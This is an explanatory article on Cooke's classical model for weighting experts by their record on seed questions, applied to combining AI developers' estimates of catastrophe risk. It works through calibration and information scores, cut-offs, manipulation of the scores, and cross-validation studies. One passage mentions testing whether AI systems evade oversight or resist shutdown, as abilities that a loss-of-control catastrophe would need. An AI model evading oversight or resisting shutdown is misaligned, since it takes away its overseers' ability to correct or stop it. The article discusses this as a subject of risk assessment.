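# Weighting AI developers' risk estimates by their record on seed questions

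## Why weight one developer's risk estimate more than another's?

Performance weighting combines several experts' judgements into one, giving more weight to experts who do well on a set of questions whose answers an analyst can check. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed one version, called the classical model, in 1988, and analysts have since used it in fields including volcanology and investment banking. The same idea could apply to advanced AI. The companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers" for short) have to judge how likely their technology is to cause a catastrophe, and people across the industry give very different answers.

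Those answers matter most before an irreversible step, such as letting AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can follow. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. He wrote that week that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work catches up (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). Companies in such a pact would have to decide together when the next step is safe enough. A rule like "go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is below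 1%" does not settle much if one member thinks the chance is nil and another puts it at one in four.

### What people in the industry have said

The industry's shorthand for the number in question is p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Five public figures from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of the spread:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance on 17 September 2025 that things go "really, really badly". Amodei was answering a question about p(doom) and named no period, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
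- Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, again with no period. The figure appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), from June of that year.
- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote on 9 September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the post.
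- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, as Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reported.
- Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. Turner was speaking at a summit on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

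None of the five presented their number as a company's position. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" in his post, and Anna Wang, an Anthropic colleague who joined the same discussion, noted that she was writing in a personal capacity. A chief executive's number comes closer to a company's view, but a board has not agreed to what its chief executive tells an interviewer. To weight developers, a scheme would need one figure that each company endorses, and some senior people would find that hard to supply. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" on a 2025 podcast without quantifying it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that he did not know his probability of literal extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Altman's p(doom) only as above zero.

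The risk estimates of Amodei, Musk and Hubinger, who all work at companies training frontier models, are within a factor of about two and a half of one another. The gap grows to tenfold or more only when the comparison includes people at the edge of that group, such as Huang, whose company chiefly supplies the chips. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of a start-up called AMI Labs, is also at the edge. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun gave no number, though he has called doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Leaders who decline to give a number may have low estimates, in which case the true spread among developers is wider than the published one.

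Part of the spread also comes from people answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover all of these. The periods differ too. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, a little over four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. If most of the danger lies in systems not yet built, the share by then would be smaller, and a person could accept Hubinger's figure while staying fairly close to Huang's. Catastrophe estimates are therefore only fit to be combined if they all name the same event and the same period.

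### Averages, eminence and records

Suppose three developers answer the same question with estimates of 0.5%, 10% and 25%. The simplest way to combine them is to weight them equally, which gives an average of about 12%. Equal weighting requires no data and no judgement of the developers, so it is the baseline that any more complex scheme has to beat.

The plain average has drawbacks, though. The lowest estimate hardly affects it. If the first developer said 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the average would move from 11.8% to 11.7%. The choice of panel matters much more. If a fourth developer also said 0.5%, the average would drop to 9%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

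Unequal weights can move the result much further. If the lowest estimate gets 80% of the weight and each of the others gets 10%, the pooled figure is about 4%. It rises to 21% if the highest estimate gets the 80% instead. Both figures exceed a 1% limit, and the 25% estimate alone breaks that limit whenever it carries more than 4% of the weight. Under a strict limit, weighting would therefore change the decision only if it gave almost no weight to the developer with the highest estimate. This could happen, because the classical model gives zero weight to experts who score below a cut-off.

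Equally eminent researchers disagree about the risk, so eminence cannot decide whose estimate should get more weight. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the work behind today's AI. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Bengio is deeply concerned, and LeCun does not share that concern. Hinton has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

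Evidence from other fields also suggests that reputation is a poor basis for weighting experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed attempts to do this and found that weights based on citations of an expert's papers could produce combined judgements with very poor accuracy. When experts on six panels rated one another, the ratings tracked years of experience and publication records but not how well people did when tested. Few studies have looked at this, so the finding is suggestive at best. Mutual rating would have a further problem in AI, because the raters are rivals, some of them on bad terms. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", and Huang thinks that AI leaders who spread doomsday narratives "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

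Developers could also debate their estimates until they agree. In the Delphi method, a structured version of this, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds and revise them after seeing everyone else's. Colson and Cooke worry that such methods can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics.

The remaining possible reason is the developers' records. It seems reasonable to listen more to a developer that has been right about AI more often than another, or more honest about what it did not know, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

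### Seed questions and target questions

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents. The study documented how it had obtained probabilities from experts, which opened the process to scientific review. The experts disagreed widely. Serious accidents were too rare for experience to show who was right, and the commission still had to work out how to check and combine such judgements. In 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against data, and Cooke set out the full method in a 1991 book.

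Experts answer two kinds of question. A target question is one the decision depends on, and nobody can check its answer in time. A seed question is one from the same field whose answer the expert does not know but the analyst does, or soon will. The analyst uses the experts' answers to the seed questions to set their weights, then combines their answers to the target questions using those weights. For AI, the target question is the probability of a catastrophe. A seed question might be about the best score any model will reach on a named test by next June.

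A 2012 study of the North American Great Lakes by Rothlisberger and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe, used both seed and target questions. The researchers wanted to know the cost of the damage done by foreign species that ships had brought in through the St. Lawrence Seaway. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions were about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. US agencies released those figures only after the experts had answered. Some target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025. Others asked what the quantities would have been if the foreign species had never arrived, which nobody can ever observe.

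Good seed questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke give the population of Venice as an example of a general knowledge question to avoid. Experts do no better than other people on such questions, and their answers do not predict how well they will do in their own field. Seed questions have to be precise enough for everyone to read them in the same way, and close enough to the target for a sceptic to care about the result. The people who must act on the answer will reject even carefully computed weights if they do not believe that the seed questions test the right skill.

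### Calibration and informativeness

To see what counts as a good answer when an expert is supposed to be unsure, suppose three people forecast the next day's highest temperature every day for a year. Each gives a range and is meant to be 90% sure that the true figure will fall inside it.

The first person has looked up the city's climate and knows that the high is between −2 and 30 degrees on nine days in ten, so she gives that range every day. She is right 90% of the time, as often as she said she would be. This match between stated confidence and results is called calibration. But her range is too wide to help anyone choose a coat. The second person gives a different one-degree range each day and is right on four days in ten. His ranges are highly informative, meaning narrow compared with everything that might have happened, but anyone who relied on his stated 90% confidence would be wrong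 most of the time. The third person gives a four-degree range and is right on nine days in ten. Her forecast is the most useful of the three, and identifying it takes both measures, because calibration alone can't distinguish her from the first person and narrowness alone would rank the second person above her.

The classical model scores experts on both calibration and precision, but calibration counts for more in practice, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving precise estimates. A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe "somewhere between 0 and 90%" will rarely be proved wrong, but gives the other developers nothing to act on. Huang's estimate of zero implies a clear course of action, so he needs a good record before others rely on it.

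An expert's score depends partly on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges should expect one miss, but has a 7% chance of three or more. The chance of five or more is only 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for that many. Calibration scores in the classical model work in this way, measuring how plausible the expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were sound.

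On that measure, well-qualified people differ widely. In the Great Lakes study, where all nine experts had strong credentials, scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of the 320 experts did well enough not to be rejected by a statistical test at the usual 5% level. Yet about four in five studies had at least one expert who passed. The main argument for weighting by record is that most panels include someone whose stated uncertainty deserves to be taken at face value, and job titles are a poor guide to who that is.

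### Can a record stand in for data?

Shendruk, a data journalist, rejects p(doom) estimates altogether. She considers each one a hunch expressed as a percentage, backed by the speaker's reputation rather than by any measurement, and says pooling them only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

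Performance weighting answers the half of this objection that concerns reputation by using a tested record instead. The other half remains, because a record is evidence about the forecaster and adds none about extinction itself. The record helps only if the seed questions measure the skill that the target question requires.

Cooke's own school accepts that its method doesn't suit every target. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier paper by Cooke and Goossens, in which the ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. This could be measured in principle but not in practice, and there are related measurements, such as tests on other organisms. At the other extreme is the behaviour of a god, on which there are no measurements and no expertise. An AI catastrophe falls somewhere in between. Nobody has observed one, but researchers can test whether today's systems evade oversight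 or resist being shut down, abilities that a catastrophe through loss of control would probably require.

Colson and Cooke also cite a 2014 paper by Morgan, which warns that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Turner made much the same point about the one-in-three figure when he said, "It depends on what we do next." A developer's catastrophe estimate is partly a forecast of what it and other developers will do.

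## How does Cooke's classical model turn answers into weights?

The classical model computes a calibration score and an information score from each expert's answers to the seed questions, and multiplies the two to get the expert's weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the formulas. The model is named after classical statistics because its calibration score is the p-value of an ordinary hypothesis test.

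An expert answers each question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true answer is at or below the first number, a 50% chance that it is at or below the second, and a 95% chance that it is at or below the third. A developer forecasting the best score that any model will reach on a named test by next June might answer 40, 55 and 80. This would mean the developer is 90% sure that the score will be between 40 and 80, and thinks 55 is as likely to be too high as too low.

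This format suits quantities, whereas a catastrophe is a yes-or-no event. Cooke's 1991 book also has a version for such events, but analysts have rarely used it and the standard software, Excalibur, does not include it. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one study. Using the model on catastrophe estimates would therefore extend it beyond its usual use, since analysts would use developers' answers about quantities to weight their estimates of a probability.

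### Four bins and a p-value

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: up to the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above that. If an expert's stated uncertainty is sound, the true answers should fall into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N seed questions the analyst works out the share s_k of true answers in each bin k and computes

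T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly and grows as they differ more.

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with sound ranges would get a T at least this large through bad luck. Given many seeds, and assuming that they are independent, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (Four shares that must add up to one leave three free to vary.) So

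calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It depends on where the misses fall as well as how many there are. An expert who misses three of ten seeds scores 0.31 if one true answer lies below the expert's range, two lie above it, and the other seven split four and three around the median. The score drops to 0.036 if all three misses lie above the range and five of the other seven answers lie above the median. In the second case the expert guesses too low, which a count of misses would not show.

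Ten seeds are a common choice, but they make the test coarse. Sound ranges should leave half an answer in each outer bin on average, so the closest possible fit is one answer in each outer bin and four in each inner one. Hanea and Nane note that this best case scores only 0.83, and that a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. An exact calculation would give the best case a 1, because every possible result has a T at least as large. The score is lower because the model uses the chi-square curve, which is a poor approximation with so few seeds. When Hanea and Nane simulated T, its distribution was far from chi-square at ten seeds and close to it at 100.

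Hanea and Nane also describe two experts who gave the same ranges on ten seeds and differed only in four medians, all of which the first expert got exactly right. The model counts an answer equal to the median in the bin below it, so these four answers upset the balance between the inner bins, and the first expert scored 0.39 while the second scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between scores above about 0.05. Those differences still affect the weights, however, and with equal information scores the second expert would get about twice the weight of the first.

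### How narrow the ranges are

To measure how narrow an expert's ranges are, the analyst compares each one with a background range for that question. This is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, extended by 10% of its width at each end. If the lowest figure is 30 and the highest is 80, the background range runs from 25 to 85. The analyst usually assumes that every value in it is equally likely, but works with logarithms instead when the experts' answers span several orders of magnitude.

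The information score for one question is

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the share of the background range that bin k covers. An expert's overall score is the average over all the seeds. The true answer enters only by helping to set the background range, so anyone can get a high information score by stating narrow ranges.

Hanea and Nane give examples with a background range of 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the spread, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.14. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though their 90% range is three times as wide, because the expert has put a 45% chance on the two-point interval from 15 to 17. The score therefore measures how concentrated the probability is, which differs a little from the width of the range.

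The background range depends on the whole panel's answers, so one expert's extreme answer widens it for everybody. This raises all the other experts' information scores and shrinks the relative differences between them. Because the range varies from panel to panel, analysts cannot compare information scores across panels.

### Three imaginary developers

Suppose three developers answer the same ten seed questions and estimate the probability of the same catastrophe over the same period. Developer A gives wide ranges, B's ranges are roughly 40% as wide as A's, and C's are roughly 20% as wide as A's.

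| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 5, 3 | 0, 1, 3, 6 |
| T | 0.89 | 8.56 | 24.38 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.036 | 0.00002 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.83 | 0.064 | 0.00005 |
| Weight | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.006% |
| Catastrophe estimate | 1% | 5% | 20% |

B's shares are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first bin adds nothing to the sum. The others add 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162, 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.053 and 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538. The total is 0.428, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 8.56. Most of this comes from the three answers above B's 95% quantiles. A well-calibrated expert would average 0.5 such answers in ten questions.

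The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the three estimates: 0.928 × 1% + 0.072 × 5% + 0.00006 × 20%, or about 1.3%. C's 20% estimate of the chance of catastrophe adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. Equal weights would give a forecast of 8.7%.

The classical model weights experts but doesn't change their answers. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", partly because people assume "calibration" means that analysts correct the experts, as engineers correct a faulty gauge. In this example, six of the ten true answers were higher than C thought at all likely. If the seeds were about how capable AI would become, C has underestimated progress, and someone who believed that faster progress means more danger might want to raise C's 20%. The model can't make that correction and can only give C's estimate less weight.

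### Why calibration dominates

Calibration affects an expert's weight more than information does because it varies far more between experts. Within a panel, information scores typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary over several orders of magnitude (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

The difference arises because the information score depends on the logarithm of the ranges' width, so halving all of an expert's ranges adds only about 0.6, while the calibration score falls almost exponentially as T rises. Between B's T and C's, the calibration score drops by a factor of roughly 2.5 for every two-point rise in T. B would need an information score of 23 to match A's weight, and the highest that Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in older studies was 3.81.

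Cooke deliberately chose a measure of information that changes slowly, so that it matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

The drawback is that a single answer can matter a great deal. If one of the three answers above B's range had landed just inside it, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.036 to 0.12, its weight from 7% to 21%, and the pooled forecast from 1.3% to 1.9%. Real panels are similarly sensitive. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, acknowledges that dropping one of ten seeds and recomputing often changes the pooled forecast's own calibration score by a factor of two or three.

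### Who gets no weight at all

The full formula for the weight of expert e includes a cut-off, α:

w_e = calibration_e × information_e if calibration_e ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one. Theory requires the cut-off, α, to be above zero, for reasons of honesty explained below, but does not specify its value. In the model's early days, the statistician Simon French suggested choosing it by scoring the pooled forecast. For any α, the pool gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the seeds, so the analyst can score it like another expert. The analyst keeps the α that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The analyst needs to try only a few values, because the pool changes only when α passes an expert's calibration score.

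The candidate pools are all three developers, A and B, or A alone. A already has the best calibration score possible with ten seeds. Adding B could improve the pool only by making it more informative, and with B's weight at 7% the gain could not exceed 6%. Unless B's ranges happened to fit closely inside A's, the optimiser would select A alone, and the pooled forecast would be A's 1%.

It is common for one expert to receive all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Cooke usually argues that giving experts zero weight does not mean rejecting them, because a smaller group already captures what they had to say. Experts with zero weight also help to set the background range, and the study records their reasoning. This defence is persuasive when the experts roughly agree on the target question, but it fails here because A's 1% does not capture C's 20%.

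Some analysts avoid the problem by setting the cut-off differently. One option is a conventional threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.05, the latter of which would exclude both B and C. Another, which the volcanologist Willy Aspinall prefers, is to set α so low that everybody keeps some weight. Cooke concedes that this has worked well in practice, but he thinks it isn't really consistent with the theory behind the scores.

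Cooke and Goossens accept a slightly worse pooled forecast so that influence follows performance and experts have less reason to tilt their answers. When they used real data to search for the weights that gave the best pooled forecast, an expert's weight bore little relation to the expert's performance. In one of their studies, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast office rents in Dutch cities, and the cut-off left the first manager with all the weight. A pool of the first and third managers would have scored higher, but the second manager had a better calibration score than the third (0.15 against 0.02), so no cut-off could include the third and exclude the second.

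### Global and item weights

The weights so far are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights vary from question to question. The calibration score stays the same, but the analyst replaces the average information score with the one for the question at hand:

w_e,i = calibration_e × information_e,i if calibration_e ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Experts can then reduce their own influence on questions they know little about by giving a wide range. If A's information score on one question were 0.3 instead of 1.0, and B's and C's scores stayed at their averages, A's weight on that question would fall from 93% to 79% and B's would rise to 21%.

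Item weighting works only if experts know when they know less. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights improve as experts get more training in probability, and say that analysts use global weights unless item weights do markedly better. Item weights gave the higher combined score in 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran. They would be hard to use on catastrophe estimates, because a developer that says only "5%" has given no range from which the analyst could tell how confident it was.

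### Does the score encourage honest answers?

Cooke wanted weights that give experts no reason to misreport what they believe. The standard tool for this is a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives experts their highest expected score only if they state their true beliefs. The dispute over whether the classical model has this property dates to at least 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each variable. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, counts Clemen among the critics who pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

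Cooke claims that his scores are "asymptotically strictly proper for average probabilities", which is weaker than claiming that they reward honesty on each variable. Cooke and Goossens explain this with a thought experiment. An expert gives quantiles for a large number of questions and only then learns how the scoring works. She may not change her answers, but she may change the labels 5%, 50% and 95% that apply to all of them. To maximise her expected weight, she would choose the labels that match her true beliefs.

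Cooke (2016) gives the proof in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. An honest expert expects her calibration score to be equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so she expects it to average about one half however many seeds there are. If she misstates her probabilities, she should expect T to grow in proportion to the number of seeds, so that her score eventually falls below any fixed cut-off and her weight goes to zero. Giving narrower ranges cannot offset this, because the proof assumes that the information score stays within fixed limits. It also assumes that her beliefs about the seeds are independent and give the same bin probabilities on every question.

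Ten seeds are far too few to approximate the long run. Suppose a developer presents its 80% ranges as 90% ranges, so that it really expects shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Its average T rises from about 3.1 to about 4.3, which is hard to tell from ordinary bad luck, while its narrower ranges earn a higher information score. With 100 seeds, the average T would be about 12, giving a calibration score below 0.01, and the exaggeration would substantially reduce the developer's weight.

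A developer could do better still by adjusting its answers one at a time. On one question it gives a range that it is sure is too high, and on another a range that it is sure is too low. On four questions it sets the median below any plausible answer and the 95% quantile above any plausible answer. On the last four it sets the 5% quantile below any plausible answer and the median above. The counts would be 1, 4, 4, 1, for a calibration score of 0.83, while honest answers would average about 0.5. The developer can also raise its information score by making the unused half of each range very narrow. All ten answers would be dishonest. Cooke's theorem concerns the labels on the whole set of answers, and this scheme breaks its assumption that the bin probabilities are the same on every question. The theorem therefore does not rule the scheme out, and the answer to Clemen's question is no.

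Cooke replies that a rule that rewards honesty on each question is the wrong tool for setting weights. In *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022), he imagines an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Under the standard rules, heads and tails earn this expert the same score, so the total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads would show that something was badly wrong with the forecast.

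His second example has two people forecasting rain on 1,000 days. Each gives ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%), using each one on 100 days. For the first forecaster, the share of rainy days matches the probability every time, so it rains on 5 of the 100 days given 5%. For the second, it rains on every day given more than 50% and on no others. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly calibrated, yet the quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule, gives the second the better score, 0.835 against 0.665.

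This example is weaker evidence against the quadratic score than Cooke thinks. Somebody who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong on a quarter of days with the first forecaster and never with the second. The quadratic score gives credit for telling wet days from dry ones, which is a real skill. Cooke's objection is stronger when a decision depends on the size of the probability, as it does with a 1% limit on catastrophe risk. It never rained when the second forecaster said "5%", so a user who took that number literally would take precautions that were not needed.

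Other scores, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), lie between the two positions. CRPS measures the distance between a whole stated distribution and the outcome. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) reports that combinations based on a scale-free CRPS are competitive with the classical model on calibration and on the error of the median. It also finds that CRPS penalizes poor calibration less. Cooke gives the example of a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert who wrongly rules out 30% of that range can have the same expected score as one who rules out 60%, because the second expert's narrower distribution offsets the extra misses.

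### Why not reward the probability given to what happened?

A simpler method, likelihood weighting, makes each expert's weight proportional to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, advise against likelihood weights, mainly because they did worse than performance weights on real data. Another objection is that they reward overconfidence.

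Suppose a developer's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that the best score on a test will be in the 50s, a 35% chance that it will be in the 60s and a 25% chance that it will be in the 70s. Its expected score is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 if it reports these probabilities, but 0.4 if it claims to be certain of the 50s. It always does best by assigning 100% to the most likely outcome, however unsure it is. The logarithm of the same probability is a strictly proper score and removes this incentive, but it is never above zero, so it cannot be used as a weight without modification.

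Cooke and colleagues tested likelihood weights on data from five earlier studies and got erratic results. In a study of groundwater, two experts had almost identical information scores, but the one with a calibration score of 0.44 received 9% of the weight and the one with 0.087 received 90%. In a study of fine particles in the air, 72% went to the expert with the least informative ranges, so likelihood weights do not always favour narrow answers in practice. Performance weights gave a pooled forecast with a higher combined score in all five studies, but that comparison favours them because Cooke and colleagues had chosen the cut-off to maximise that score on the same seeds. The comparison on likelihood is more telling, because only likelihood weights aim to maximise it, yet they gave the pooled forecast with the highest likelihood in only two of the five studies.

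## Do performance weights beat a plain average?

Performance weights looked clearly better than equal weights when Cooke and Goossens compared the two across the first 45 studies to use the classical model. They judged each pooled forecast by its combined score on the study's seed questions, which is its calibration score multiplied by its information score. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in 44 of the studies, and the exception was a panel on ammonia.

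The plain average performs better than this suggests. In 25 studies it was better calibrated than the best single expert, and its calibration score was 0.05 or lower in only seven studies. Averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide range, which is likely to contain the true answer. Performance weights usually beat the plain average by being slightly better calibrated and much more informative.

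The comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that this was a weakness, because forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up. The cut-off was also set at the value that gave the weighted pool its highest score on those questions. This gives such a pool an advantage over the plain average, though no theorem guarantees that it will score higher.

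### Holding seeds back

The best test would use the answers to the target questions, but these rarely arrive. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later observed the targets in only two of the 45 older studies, and in none of the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they use some of the seeds (the training set) to set the weights and score the pool on the others (the test set).

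Clemen was the first to test performance weights on seeds that hadn't been used to set them, in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, recomputed the weights from the others, and scored the new pool's forecasts for the missing seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat the plain average in nine of his 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well 21% of the time, so Clemen saw no significant difference. He compared the plain average to an index fund, which stock market experts never seem to beat.

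Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same design on more of the data. In 2008 they found that performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies. When they extended the work to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), the difference was no longer significant. Neither result is very reliable. Cooke compared their 2008 scores with the published ones and could not identify six of the studies. For a panel on space debris, Lin and Cheng gave the weighted pool a combined score of 0.000006, against a published score of 0.25. For one on sulphur trioxide, they gave 2.53 instead of 0.55, so the discrepancies did not all favour one side.

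Cooke also objects to removing seeds one at a time. His example uses the simpler likelihood weights. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weights and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets 32%, because the second expert then has the greater weight. Over ten tosses, the pool's likelihood falls to about a hundredth of what it would be with the original weights.

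An exact tie makes the effect look larger than it usually would be. The example also shows that the weights are fragile in real use, since one missing toss can move them from even to four to one.

In his reply to Clemen, Cooke split the seeds in half instead. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds, set the weights on one half and scored the pool on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 runs. Cooke puts the probability of this by luck at 0.12%, but that is the chance of 21 or more wins. The chance of 20 or more is 0.47%. The two runs from each study share the same experts, so it is safer to count studies rather than runs. Performance weights won both runs in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one run in each of the other two. Without the two ties, luck alone would produce nine or more wins in 11 studies about 3% of the time.

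Splitting the seed questions in half removes the bias that Cooke complained about, but it requires a lot of them. This method also tests weights based on half the evidence that the real study used.

### Trying every split

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani published a much larger test in 2014. They used every possible division of the seeds into a training set and a test set, which means 1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat a plain average in 45 of the 62 studies. The probability of that happening by luck would be 0.02% if the studies were independent, but they were not quite independent, because Eggstaff and colleagues had broken the largest studies into parts that shared the same experts to save computing time. After Colson and Cooke removed those parts and the studies that were also in their own newer set, performance weights still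 beat a plain average in 31 of the remaining 40.

The drawback of using every split is that many are uninformative. With only two or three training seeds, good and bad experts get similar calibration scores, so the weights stay close to equal and change a lot from one split to the next. With only one or two test seeds, the two pools are hard to tell apart. Colson and Cooke settled on training with 80% of the seeds, at which point the weights are fairly stable and similar to those the study itself would use. In a study with ten seeds, the analyst trains on eight, tests on two, and averages the results over all 45 ways of choosing the two.

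On this test, performance weights beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 newer studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. Every training share from 50% to 90% gave a significant result, not just 80%. But the advantage was smaller on held-back seeds, where the weighted pool's combined score was typically 1.4 times that of the plain average, compared with 3.4 times on the seeds used to set the weights.

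Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later extended the set to 49 studies. Performance weights beat a plain average in 42 of them, typically by a factor of 1.6. Unless some of the older results changed, performance weights must have done better in all 16 added studies.

Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him. Mazzuchi, for example, worked on both the 2014 test and the 2020 update. The outsiders (Clemen, and Lin and Cheng) got weaker results, but they used a cruder method, and Lin and Cheng's numbers are doubtful. Coding errors also seem to have favoured Cooke's method. In a 2011 test by Flandoli and colleagues, the weighted pool narrowly beat the plain average in a study of Vesuvius, with a combined score of 0.38 against 0.37. Cooke reports that their program had faults, and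 that the separate program Eggstaff wrote for the 2014 test puts the plain average clearly ahead, with 0.38 against 0.23 for the weighted pool. The case for performance weights therefore rests largely on Eggstaff's program, which Colson and Cooke corrected and checked against the standard software.

### Narrower ranges, at some cost in calibration

Performance weights beat the plain average on held-back seeds because they are more informative, even though their calibration is worse. Colson and Cooke found that, with 80% of the seeds in the training set, the weighted pool had about twice the information score of the plain average but only three-quarters of its calibration score. In the larger set of 49 studies, the average calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for the plain average. Doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges,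 which Cooke and colleagues consider well worth a modest loss of calibration.

The loss may be larger than it looks, because a test on two seeds is bad at detecting overconfidence. If a pool's 90% ranges contained the answer 90% of the time, its calibration score on two seeds would average 0.56. If they contained it only 75% of the time, with misses equally likely on either side, the score would still average 0.44. An overconfident pool like this, with twice the information, would easily beat the well-calibrated one on the combined score. With more test seeds, the overconfident pool's calibration score would fall much further, and the order could be reversed.

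Whether a narrower range is worth more misses depends on the decision. Somebody planning a fishing budget may gladly accept a range half as wide that misses the true value a little more often. AI developers who have agreed to stop at a 1% risk of catastrophe have more to lose from a pooled range that is too narrow.

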